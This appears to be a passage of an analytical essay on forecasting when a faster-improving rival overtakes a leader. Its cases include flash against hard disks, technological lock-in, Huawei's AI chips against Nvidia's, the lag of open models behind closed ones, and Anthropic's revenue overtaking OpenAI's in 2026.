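On this curve, going from a 1% share to 50% takes 4.6 × T years, or 23 years if T is 5 years. Starting from 0.1% instead adds 11 or 12 years. T is longer for power stations, which last for decades, than for phones. A forecaster who wants the date when a technology dominates its market must add this delay to the date when it becomes cheaper.

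### Flash memory against hard disks

Flash memory stores data on chips with no moving parts, while hard disks store it magnetically on spinning platters. Singh and colleagues estimate from patents that solid-state memory, which includes flash, improves 41.2% a year and magnetic storage 19.5%, so Magee's rule should apply here if it applies anywhere.

The table gives rough American retail prices per gigabyte. The last column shows when flash would cost the same as disk if prices kept changing at the rates of the preceding period.

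| Year | Flash | Hard disk | Ratio | Predicted crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $250 | $1 | 250 | – |
| 2008 | $3 | $0.20 | 15 | 2013 |
| 2013 | $0.70 | $0.05 | 14 | more than a century away |
| 2022 | $0.08 | $0.014 | 6 | about 2040 |

Between 2003 and 2008, the price per gigabyte fell by 59% a year for flash and 28% a year for disks, a difference of 0.56 in continuous rates. Flash still cost 15 times as much as disk in 2008, so at those rates the prices would be equal in ln 15 / 0.56 years, or just under five. A forecaster in 2008 therefore had good reason to expect flash to match disk on price in 2013. But over the next five years, flash prices fell by only about 25% a year, almost the same rate as disk prices, and in 2013 a gigabyte of flash still cost 14 times as much.

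The prediction that the gap would take more than a century to close isn't a serious forecast, because the two rates were nearly equal. Singh and colleagues' rates give no better a forecast here. They differ by 0.217, which would have closed the 2008 gap by the end of 2020, but flash still cost several times as much as disk then.

Professional forecasters also had to keep postponing the date. In 2015, David Floyer of the research firm Wikibon predicted that flash would be the cheapest medium for almost all storage from 2016, after accounting for data compression and sharing. In 2021, he expected flash drives to become cheaper than hard disks in 2026. A shortage in late 2025, when AI data centers were buying large amounts of storage, pushed flash prices up again.

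Disk prices fell more slowly after flash became a threat than before, so this doesn't look like a clear case of the sailing-ship effect. Disks stayed ahead because the decline in flash prices slowed even more, which a forecaster looking only for a response from disk makers would have missed.

Even so, flash took over phones, music players and most laptops. A hard disk has to move an arm to find data, which takes about a hundredth of a second, and flash can be roughly a hundred times faster. Flash also uses less space and survives being dropped. In 2020, manufacturers shipped 333 million flash drives and 260 million hard disks, according to the research firm Trendfocus. But the hard disks had about five times the total capacity, since data centers still used them to store large amounts of data cheaply.

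Comparing only price per gigabyte also obscures when flash became cheaper than a hard disk for a particular device. A hard disk needs a motor, an arm and a case however little it stores, so even a small one costs perhaps $40. When flash cost $3 a gigabyte, it was cheaper for any device that needed less than 13 gigabytes, and at 8 cents a gigabyte that limit rose to 500. Flash therefore became cheaper first in the devices that needed the least storage, and later in those that needed more.

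This case doesn't clearly support or contradict Magee's rule. The market for disks in data centers is too large to count as a "resistant niche", but most people now own computers and phones without disks. Chandrasekaran, Tellis and James (2021), in *Ensuring market entry or survival during disruptive technology innovation*, find more generally that a new technology doesn't always displace the old one. Both can survive for a long time, partly because some customers use both.

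### When an early lead locks out a better technology

Solar power and flash improved while few people used them. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur considered what happens when a technology improves only as people adopt it. Users find faults, manufacturers learn from production, and other firms make compatible products, so each adopter makes the technology more attractive to the next.

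Arthur's simplest example has two technologies and identical buyers. The table shows how much a buyer gains from each technology, depending on how many people have already adopted it.

| Earlier adopters | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

B starts lower than A but improves three times as much with each adopter. The first buyer compares A's 10 with B's 4 and chooses A, which makes A even better for the second buyer. Nobody ever chooses B, so it never improves, even though Ousterhout's rule about slope and intercept would favor it. Everyone would eventually be better off with B, but no individual buyer has a reason to go first.

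In Arthur's main model, chance decides the winner. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose a buyer's preferred technology is worth 5 units more to them, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds half a unit to its value. Once A is more than ten adopters ahead, even buyers who naturally prefer B choose A, and A wins the whole market. Until then, the lead behaves like the count of heads minus tails in a series of coin tosses, so one side needs about 100 buyers on average to get ten ahead. A forecaster can be sure from the start that one technology will win, but not which one.

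Economists disagree about how often this has happened. In 1985, Paul David argued that the QWERTY keyboard had survived because typists had learned it and firms had bought it, even though August Dvorak's later layout was faster. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis answered in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was poor. Dvorak had been involved in the US Navy tests that favored it, and a more careful government study in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists. Liebowitz and Margolis also rejected the popular story that VHS beat a better video format, Betamax, pointing out that VHS tapes could record for longer.

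A stronger example is the nuclear reactor cooled by ordinary water. Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that it came to dominate because the US Navy had developed it for submarines, which gave it a head start when power companies began to order reactors. Other designs might have been better with equal investment, but hardly anyone built them, so nobody knows how good they would have become. Every claim of lock-in has the same problem, because it is impossible to observe how the losing technology would have grown.

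Arthur and Magee disagree about where improvement comes from. If Magee is right that a technology's rate of improvement depends mainly on its technical nature, an unpopular technology keeps improving and can still overtake a more popular one. Woo and Magee support this with their finding that improvement didn't slow as adoption neared its limit. But their test is weak because the periods they compare overlap. For the car, they compare engine improvement from 1896 to 1915 with improvement from 1896 to 1925.

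Price records alone rarely show whether costs fall because of growing production or the passage of time, since both produce the same pattern when production grows exponentially. Singh and colleagues cite a study of American military production in the Second World War, when output rose abruptly, which made the two causes easier to separate. Each accounted for about half of the fall in costs. If that is typical, a technology without buyers still improves, but more slowly than it did while its sales were growing.

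### Which races the faster improver won

Solar power could have failed as Arthur's technology B did. In 1980 its electricity cost far more than coal power, so few ordinary customers would have bought it. But satellites and remote equipment needed power where no grid could reach, and Japan and Germany later subsidized panels for homes. This demand kept factories growing through the decades before solar became cheaper than coal. Flash also had early buyers, the makers of cameras and music players, who paid for its small size and sturdiness long before it was cheap.

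After that, the size of the advantage in growth rate mattered more than the size of the gap. Solar started with a 25-fold gap between panel prices and their target, larger than the 15-fold gap between flash and disk prices in 2008. Solar still closed its gap because coal power hardly got cheaper, whereas disk prices were also falling by about a quarter each year. An advantage of several percentage points over a technology whose price is flat is safer than a 30-point advantage over one whose price is falling fast, if the larger advantage depends on a burst of progress that may soon end.

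The faster improver also won more completely when buyers cared mainly about the quality that was improving. A kilowatt-hour delivered at a given hour is the same from any source, so cheaper solar panels led directly to more sales. Storage buyers wanted different combinations of price, speed and capacity, so flash won some uses while it was still far more expensive per gigabyte and lost others. For typists considering a new keyboard layout, a small gain in speed would have had to make up for the effort of retraining.

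These cases don't show how often the faster improver wins. To find out, researchers would have to list pairs of rival technologies before the outcomes were known, including technologies that later failed, and follow each pair to the end. Nobody in Magee's group has published such a test, so "almost always" remains a conjecture based on the mathematics of how growth curves cross.

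## Leaders and followers in AI: chips, models and revenue

Unlike old price records, competitions that are still under way let a forecaster calculate when the follower will overtake the leader before anyone knows the result. In AI, the Chinese company Huawei is trying to catch Nvidia in chips, but it will probably remain far behind for the rest of the decade. Chinese and open models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones. Anthropic began 2025 with about a sixth of OpenAI's revenue and overtook OpenAI about half a year earlier than Anthropic's growth in 2025 implied.

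### Huawei against Nvidia

Epoch AI measures the total computing power of the AI chips each company makes in a year, expressed as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a chip that began shipping in 2022. For 2026, it estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore make a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the computing power, and their total computing power would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the ends of the confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, the share is only 6%.

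The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also estimates that Huawei's share is falling, from 5% in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and a projected 2% in 2027. A smaller rival that also grows more slowly never catches up. These figures probably overstate Huawei's position, because they rest on published specifications and its software uses the hardware less efficiently. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

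Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's production. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks before American export controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips contain Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled stacks.

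Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1 million H100-equivalents using only Chinese-made HBM in 2028, when Nvidia could produce nearly 100 million. Huawei's share would then be about 1%. The fall from 4% to 1% is partly because only the 2026 total includes chips with foreign or slower memory. The next table includes only chips with Chinese-made HBM in both years.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
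|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

On this basis, Huawei is growing faster. Its output nearly triples each year while Nvidia's doubles, so the gap halves in two years. Closing the remaining hundredfold gap would take 6.6 more halvings, or 13 years, so Huawei would catch up in 2041. The same report therefore supports both "never" and "2041", depending on whether the starting level includes a stockpile that Huawei can't replace.

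Some AI work depends more on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory than on how fast it calculates. By this measure, called memory bandwidth, the gap is 32 times instead of 71, and the same arithmetic gives 2037. In a separate comparison of individual chips, Epoch AI found that the memory bandwidth of Chinese chips grew about 24% a year from 2017 to 2025, faster than that of Western chips.

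Neither date is a serious forecast, because both extend two years of estimated growth for more than a decade. The growth in memory starts from almost nothing, because it comes from factories that Chinese firms are only now building. Meanwhile, China's chips are falling further behind. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it fits about half as many transistors into the same area as Nvidia's supplier, TSMC. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. When the leader speeds up, the same lag in years becomes a larger ratio, and Nvidia's advantage per chip will grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027.

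Epoch AI also tested how much extra high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would help Huawei. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese firms could supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would be only 11% of Nvidia's. In an optimistic case for 2030, China's capacity for making HBM is 18 times what it was at the end of 2026, and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, at most 18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. If Nvidia's output kept doubling every year, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 3% to 4.5% of Nvidia's.

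Huawei's long-term plan is to stack layers of logic to fit more transistors into a given area without better chipmaking machines. Its first AI chip made this way should arrive in 2030, but Nvidia is likely to stack more advanced layers in 2028. Export controls thus hold down both Huawei's level and its growth rate. They also block much of the diffusion that helps followers elsewhere, because a company that understands how TSMC makes a chip still can't make one without the machines.

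### Why models stay closer than chips

Chinese AI developers use imported chips as well as Huawei's, so Huawei's output understates their computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%. China's six leading AI firms also earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

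The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models, which anyone can download and run, are about three to four months behind the best closed ones. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the contest between open and closed models overlaps with the one between China and the United States. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute should be about 15 months behind. National compute totals are a poor guide to the size of any one training run, but something other than compute must help explain why the lag is only three to four months.

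Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns to computing power bring models together. They measure a language model by its loss, which gets lower as the model gets better at predicting the next word in a text. If a developer makes the best use of C units of computing, the loss is

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where 1.7 is a floor that no amount of computing can lower. Ten times as much computing removes 30% of the loss above the floor. The next tenfold increase removes 30% of what is left, so each one buys a smaller improvement.

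They then compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times as much each year. Both benefit as chips deliver 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year and algorithms make that computing go 2.8 times as far. The first developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the second's 14-fold. After t years, the difference between their losses is proportional to

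3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)

Both terms shrink towards zero. The difference between them grows at first, then shrinks towards zero too. The table gives this difference as a share of the initial loss above the floor.

| Years after the start | Richer developer's advantage in compute | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 14% |
| 3.3 | 70 times | 24% (the peak) |
| 5 | 580 times | 22% |
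| 10 | 340,000 times | 10% |
| 20 | 110 billion times | 1.4% |

The developer whose compute grows faster extends its compute lead indefinitely, but the gap in loss peaks and then shrinks until the other developer has almost caught up. The timing of the peak depends heavily on the exponent relating loss to compute. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, Gundlach and his colleagues put the peak about ten years after the start.

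They call their evidence from real models inconclusive. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens (pieces of text) were catching up with the best models overall. But a model that is cheap to use isn't always cheap to develop, because a rich company can train a large model and use it to teach a small one. When they grouped open models by size, a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing.

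This account relies on rapid diffusion as well as diminishing returns, because the calculation assumes that the developer with $1,000 gets every improvement in algorithms for free. If richer developers instead kept all their algorithms secret and the poorer one gained only from better chips, the difference in loss would peak at 65% after almost six years and still be 35% after 20 years. It would eventually disappear, but too late to matter to most forecasters.

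### How the choice of measure decides who is catching up

Whether a small difference in loss matters depends on what people use the model for. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same MIT group, divides measures of performance into those with an upper limit, such as test scores, and those without one. The gap between rich and poor developers always disappears eventually on a measure with a limit. It usually persists on the other kind, disappearing only if the measure rises extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute).

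METR's time horizon has no upper limit. Suppose a task consists of n independent steps, and a model fails at each step with probability ε. The number of steps at which it still has a 50% chance of finishing is

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − ε)

which is close to 0.69/ε. With an error rate of 1% per step, a model can manage 69 steps, and with 0.1% it can manage 693. On a test made up of ten-step tasks, these two models would score 90% and 99%. So one comparison shows a 9-point difference and the other a tenfold one, although both describe the same pair of models.

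Fogelson and his colleagues imagine two programmers who use AI. One checks the AI's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in between, so the best model and a cheap one will eventually look the same to this programmer. The other wants to hand over the longest possible job and will always benefit from a bigger model. In chess, the limit on usefulness is low. Engines can keep improving against each other, but a budget smartphone can already beat the world champion, and most players need nothing stronger.

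Claims that Chinese or open models have nearly caught up can be misleading. On a test where the best models already score above 90%, a follower can close most of the remaining gap in points while staying just as far behind in time. Developers can also prepare their models for well-known tests, which makes a follower look closer than it is on unfamiliar work.

Measuring the gap between models in months avoids the ceiling on scores, but it doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. If time horizons double every 89 days, a model that is three and a half months behind has less than half the leader's horizon. If they double every 207 days, the same lag leaves it with about 70% of the leader's horizon. In a contest that rewards only the best model, such as a bid for a single contract, even a tiny lead can win the whole reward.

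### A lead that settles at a resting level

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models diffusion directly. Gan, an economist, wanted to know how long a country could pause its AI development before a rival caught up, but the equations apply to any leader and follower. In their simplest form, the gap G between the two changes each month by

G′ = ν − a − δ × G

where ν is the leader's speed, a is the speed the follower would reach through its own research alone, and δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by copying. All of these refer to a single scale of capability. The follower gains more from copying when it is far behind, because it has more to copy.

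The gap stops changing when the leader's advantage in speed exactly balances the copying. That happens at the resting level

G* = (ν − a) / δ

which doesn't depend on where the race began. If G0 is the gap at the start, the gap after t months is

G = G* + (G0 − G*) × e^(−δt)

so the influence of the starting gap fades exponentially. Suppose the leader advances 3 points a month, the follower's own research adds 1 point, and copying closes 10% of the gap each month. The resting level is then 20 points.

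| Gap at the start | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.5 | 18.6 | 19.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 26.0 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

With copying, an eightfold difference in the starting gap almost disappears after three years. Under plain exponential growth, by contrast, a follower that starts further behind stays further behind by the same ratio if the growth rates don't change. In Davidson's argument about national economies, its disadvantage grows.

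The follower overtakes the leader only if its own research speed (a) is greater than the leader's total speed (ν), which puts the resting level below zero. If the leader in the example slows to half a point a month, the resting level is −5. A follower that starts 40 points behind then draws level after 22 months, and one that starts 5 points behind does so after 7. If a is smaller than ν, copying can bring the follower closer to the leader but never past it, because there is less to copy as the gap closes.

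The same weakness explains why a leader that stops keeps its lead longer than one might expect. At a gap of 20 points, the follower is 6.7 months behind but would need 11 months to catch up if the leader halted. Copying would help it less as the gap narrowed, so it would have to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research.

The equations also suggest why the lag between models could stay at a few months while spending diverges. At the resting level, the follower is behind by

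(1 − a/ν) / δ

months. In the example that is 6.7 months. If the leader doubles its speed to 6 points a month, the resting gap grows from 20 points to 50, but the lag rises only to 8.3 months. However fast the leader becomes, the lag can't exceed 1/δ, or 10 months. A leader with far more money could therefore build up a large advantage in capability without the lag in months changing much.

A steady lag doesn't prove that copying is responsible. A lag of three and a half months is equally consistent with a follower that does no research of its own and closes 29% of the gap each month by copying, and with one whose own research is half as fast as the leader's and that closes 14% by copying. The difference matters if the leader becomes more secretive, because without copying the first follower would stop advancing and the second would advance at half the leader's speed.

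Gan's own figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, in which the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. To match both figures, copying must close 10.6% of the gap each month and account for 81% of the follower's progress at first. At that rate, the starting gap loses half its influence in 6.5 months. Gan stresses that these numbers describe a scenario and aren't estimates for any country.

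In the full version, growing compute and help from AI make both sides faster over time. A follower at the same distance catches a halted leader in 12 months if it starts at once, but in 5.7 months if it starts two years later, because it has more compute by then. However, if the leader puts just 0.86% of its compute into research, the follower never passes it. If the leader puts in 0.5% and spends more of its compute on safety research, the follower passes it after about 20 months.

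The assumptions leave out several things that could change the outcome. There are only two developers, and a single number describes everything each can do. Copying goes only one way, so a leader that falls behind can't catch up by copying. The share δ stays the same even if the leader hides its methods or the follower steals them, and in Gan's baseline both sides' compute grows equally fast. Huawei's position shows what happens when these last two assumptions fail. A follower can copy little about chips without the machines to make them, so the resting gap from the equation is much larger for chips than for AI models.

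### Anthropic overtakes OpenAI

Anthropic's revenue race with OpenAI has already produced a crossing. Both companies usually report annualized revenue, which is roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. Anthropic began 2025 at about $1 billion a year and OpenAI at about $6 billion. During that year Anthropic's figure grew 9-fold and OpenAI's 3.3-fold. If both had continued at those rates, the crossing time from the start of 2025 would have been

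ln 6 / (ln 9 − ln 3.3) = 1.8 years

which gives October 2026, at about $51 billion. Before the crossing, Epoch AI made a similar forecast by fitting exponential curves to each company's revenue since it first reached $1 billion a year. Its central date was August 2026, with a 90% interval from February 2026 to April 2027. It also noticed that Anthropic seemed to have slowed since July 2025. The table adds the companies' own plans for 2026, as the press reported them.

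| Growth rates used | Anthropic | OpenAI | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| During 2025 | 9-fold a year | 3.3-fold | October 2026 |
| Since each reached $1 billion | 10-fold | 3.4-fold | August 2026 |
| Anthropic's since July 2025 | 7-fold | 3.4-fold | December 2026 |
| Companies' plans for 2026 | 4-fold or less | 2.2-fold | May 2027 or later |

Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's earlier than any of these dates. Peers reported in *Anthropic's Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued* that Anthropic announced annualized revenue of $30 billion in April 2026, a week after OpenAI said it was earning $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. Sri Muppidi of the technology news site The Information thought Anthropic was probably ahead even after allowing for some differences in how the two companies count sales.

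OpenAI's revenue was almost exactly on its 2025 trend. Growth of 3.3-fold a year from $20 billion gives about $24 billion at the end of February, and OpenAI reported just over $25 billion. The error came from Anthropic's growth rate, since its 2025 trend gives only $16 billion for early April. Forecasters who adjusted for a recent slowdown or trusted the companies' own plans moved the date in the wrong direction.

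*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) suggests that AI coding agents became good enough to be widely useful at about the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025. It compares this with the launch of ChatGPT, after which OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in a year before growth slowed to threefold. Anthropic's growth rates partly reflect a smaller company catching up, so the paper also gives the two companies' combined annualized revenue. This rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, so OpenAI kept growing while Anthropic overtook it. Still, the formula for crossing times assumes that neither growth rate depends on the other, which may not hold for two companies that compete for customers.

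### Revenue that the two companies count differently

OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures aren't directly comparable. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use an Anthropic model, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as a cost (Madison Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). For some sales of this kind, OpenAI records only its own share. Both methods follow American accounting rules.

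This difference briefly made it look as if OpenAI had retaken the lead. In late September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to $70 billion, up from just over $40 billion in August. Anthropic had reportedly reached $65 billion at the end of July. Nine days after the report, Mills corrected OpenAI's figure to $50 billion. The higher figure came from information for investors who wanted to see OpenAI's revenue counted the way Anthropic counts its own.

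The two figures imply that OpenAI's revenue would be about 1.4 times as large if counted by Anthropic's method. At 2025 growth rates, raising OpenAI's starting level by that factor delays the forecast crossing by four months. The error in Anthropic's growth rate moved the announced crossing by about six months. With growth this fast, the counting method mattered nearly as much as the growth rate.

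Actual quarterly revenue is a better test than annualized figures. The next table, in billions of dollars, takes Anthropic's revenue from its stock-market filing and OpenAI's from figures that Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* attributes to The Information. The third column shows OpenAI's revenue multiplied by 1.4, which assumes that the adjustment for autumn also holds for earlier quarters.

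| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI as reported | OpenAI counted in Anthropic's way |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| Second | 11.6 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Third | 17.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 |

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the second quarter by either method, before every date in the earlier table. That conclusion is fairly safe, though OpenAI's figures are less reliable than Anthropic's. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts, so its quarterly figures come from press reports citing unnamed sources. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports Anthropic's second- and third-quarter figures from its amended filing with the American market regulator. The first-quarter figure is the half-year total of $16.29 billion in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* minus the second-quarter figure. Companies usually have their yearly results audited before they go public, but not the individual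 quarters.

Anthropic's quarter-on-quarter revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, while OpenAI's rose from 18% to nearly 50%. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times) attributes OpenAI's recovery to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and more agents that automate customers' work. The recovery resembles the sailing-ship effect, in which an established technology improves in response to competition from a new one.

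OpenAI's recovery stopped the gap from widening but hardly narrowed it. Anthropic's revenue was 1.73 times OpenAI's in the second quarter and 1.70 times in the third. If both companies kept up their third-quarter growth, OpenAI would need almost eight years to catch up based on the reported figures, but anywhere from 4 to 28 years once rounding is taken into account. The estimate is nearly meaningless because OpenAI's revenue is known only to the nearest $100 million or so.

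Later reports give different figures for OpenAI's revenue. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months before and nearly 20% below its own projections for the quarter. In *AI*, a newsletter from that month, Michael Parekh (2026) put Anthropic at $81 billion and OpenAI at about $70 billion. The $70 billion figure is probably OpenAI's revenue calculated by Anthropic's method. If so, Anthropic leads by about 16% when both companies' revenue is counted the same way, while comparing $81 billion with $50 billion suggests a lead of 62%.

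Anthropic's own growth has slowed, even on the higher figure. The rise from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion in late November equals about twofold growth a year, compared with 9-fold in 2025. Extending the 2025 trend from the July figure would have given more than $130 billion by late November.

Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, told an interviewer that the number of tokens a company processes is a better guide to long-term leadership than its revenue. He has an obvious interest in that view, but OpenAI has cut its prices, so customers could be using its models much more even while its revenue is flat.
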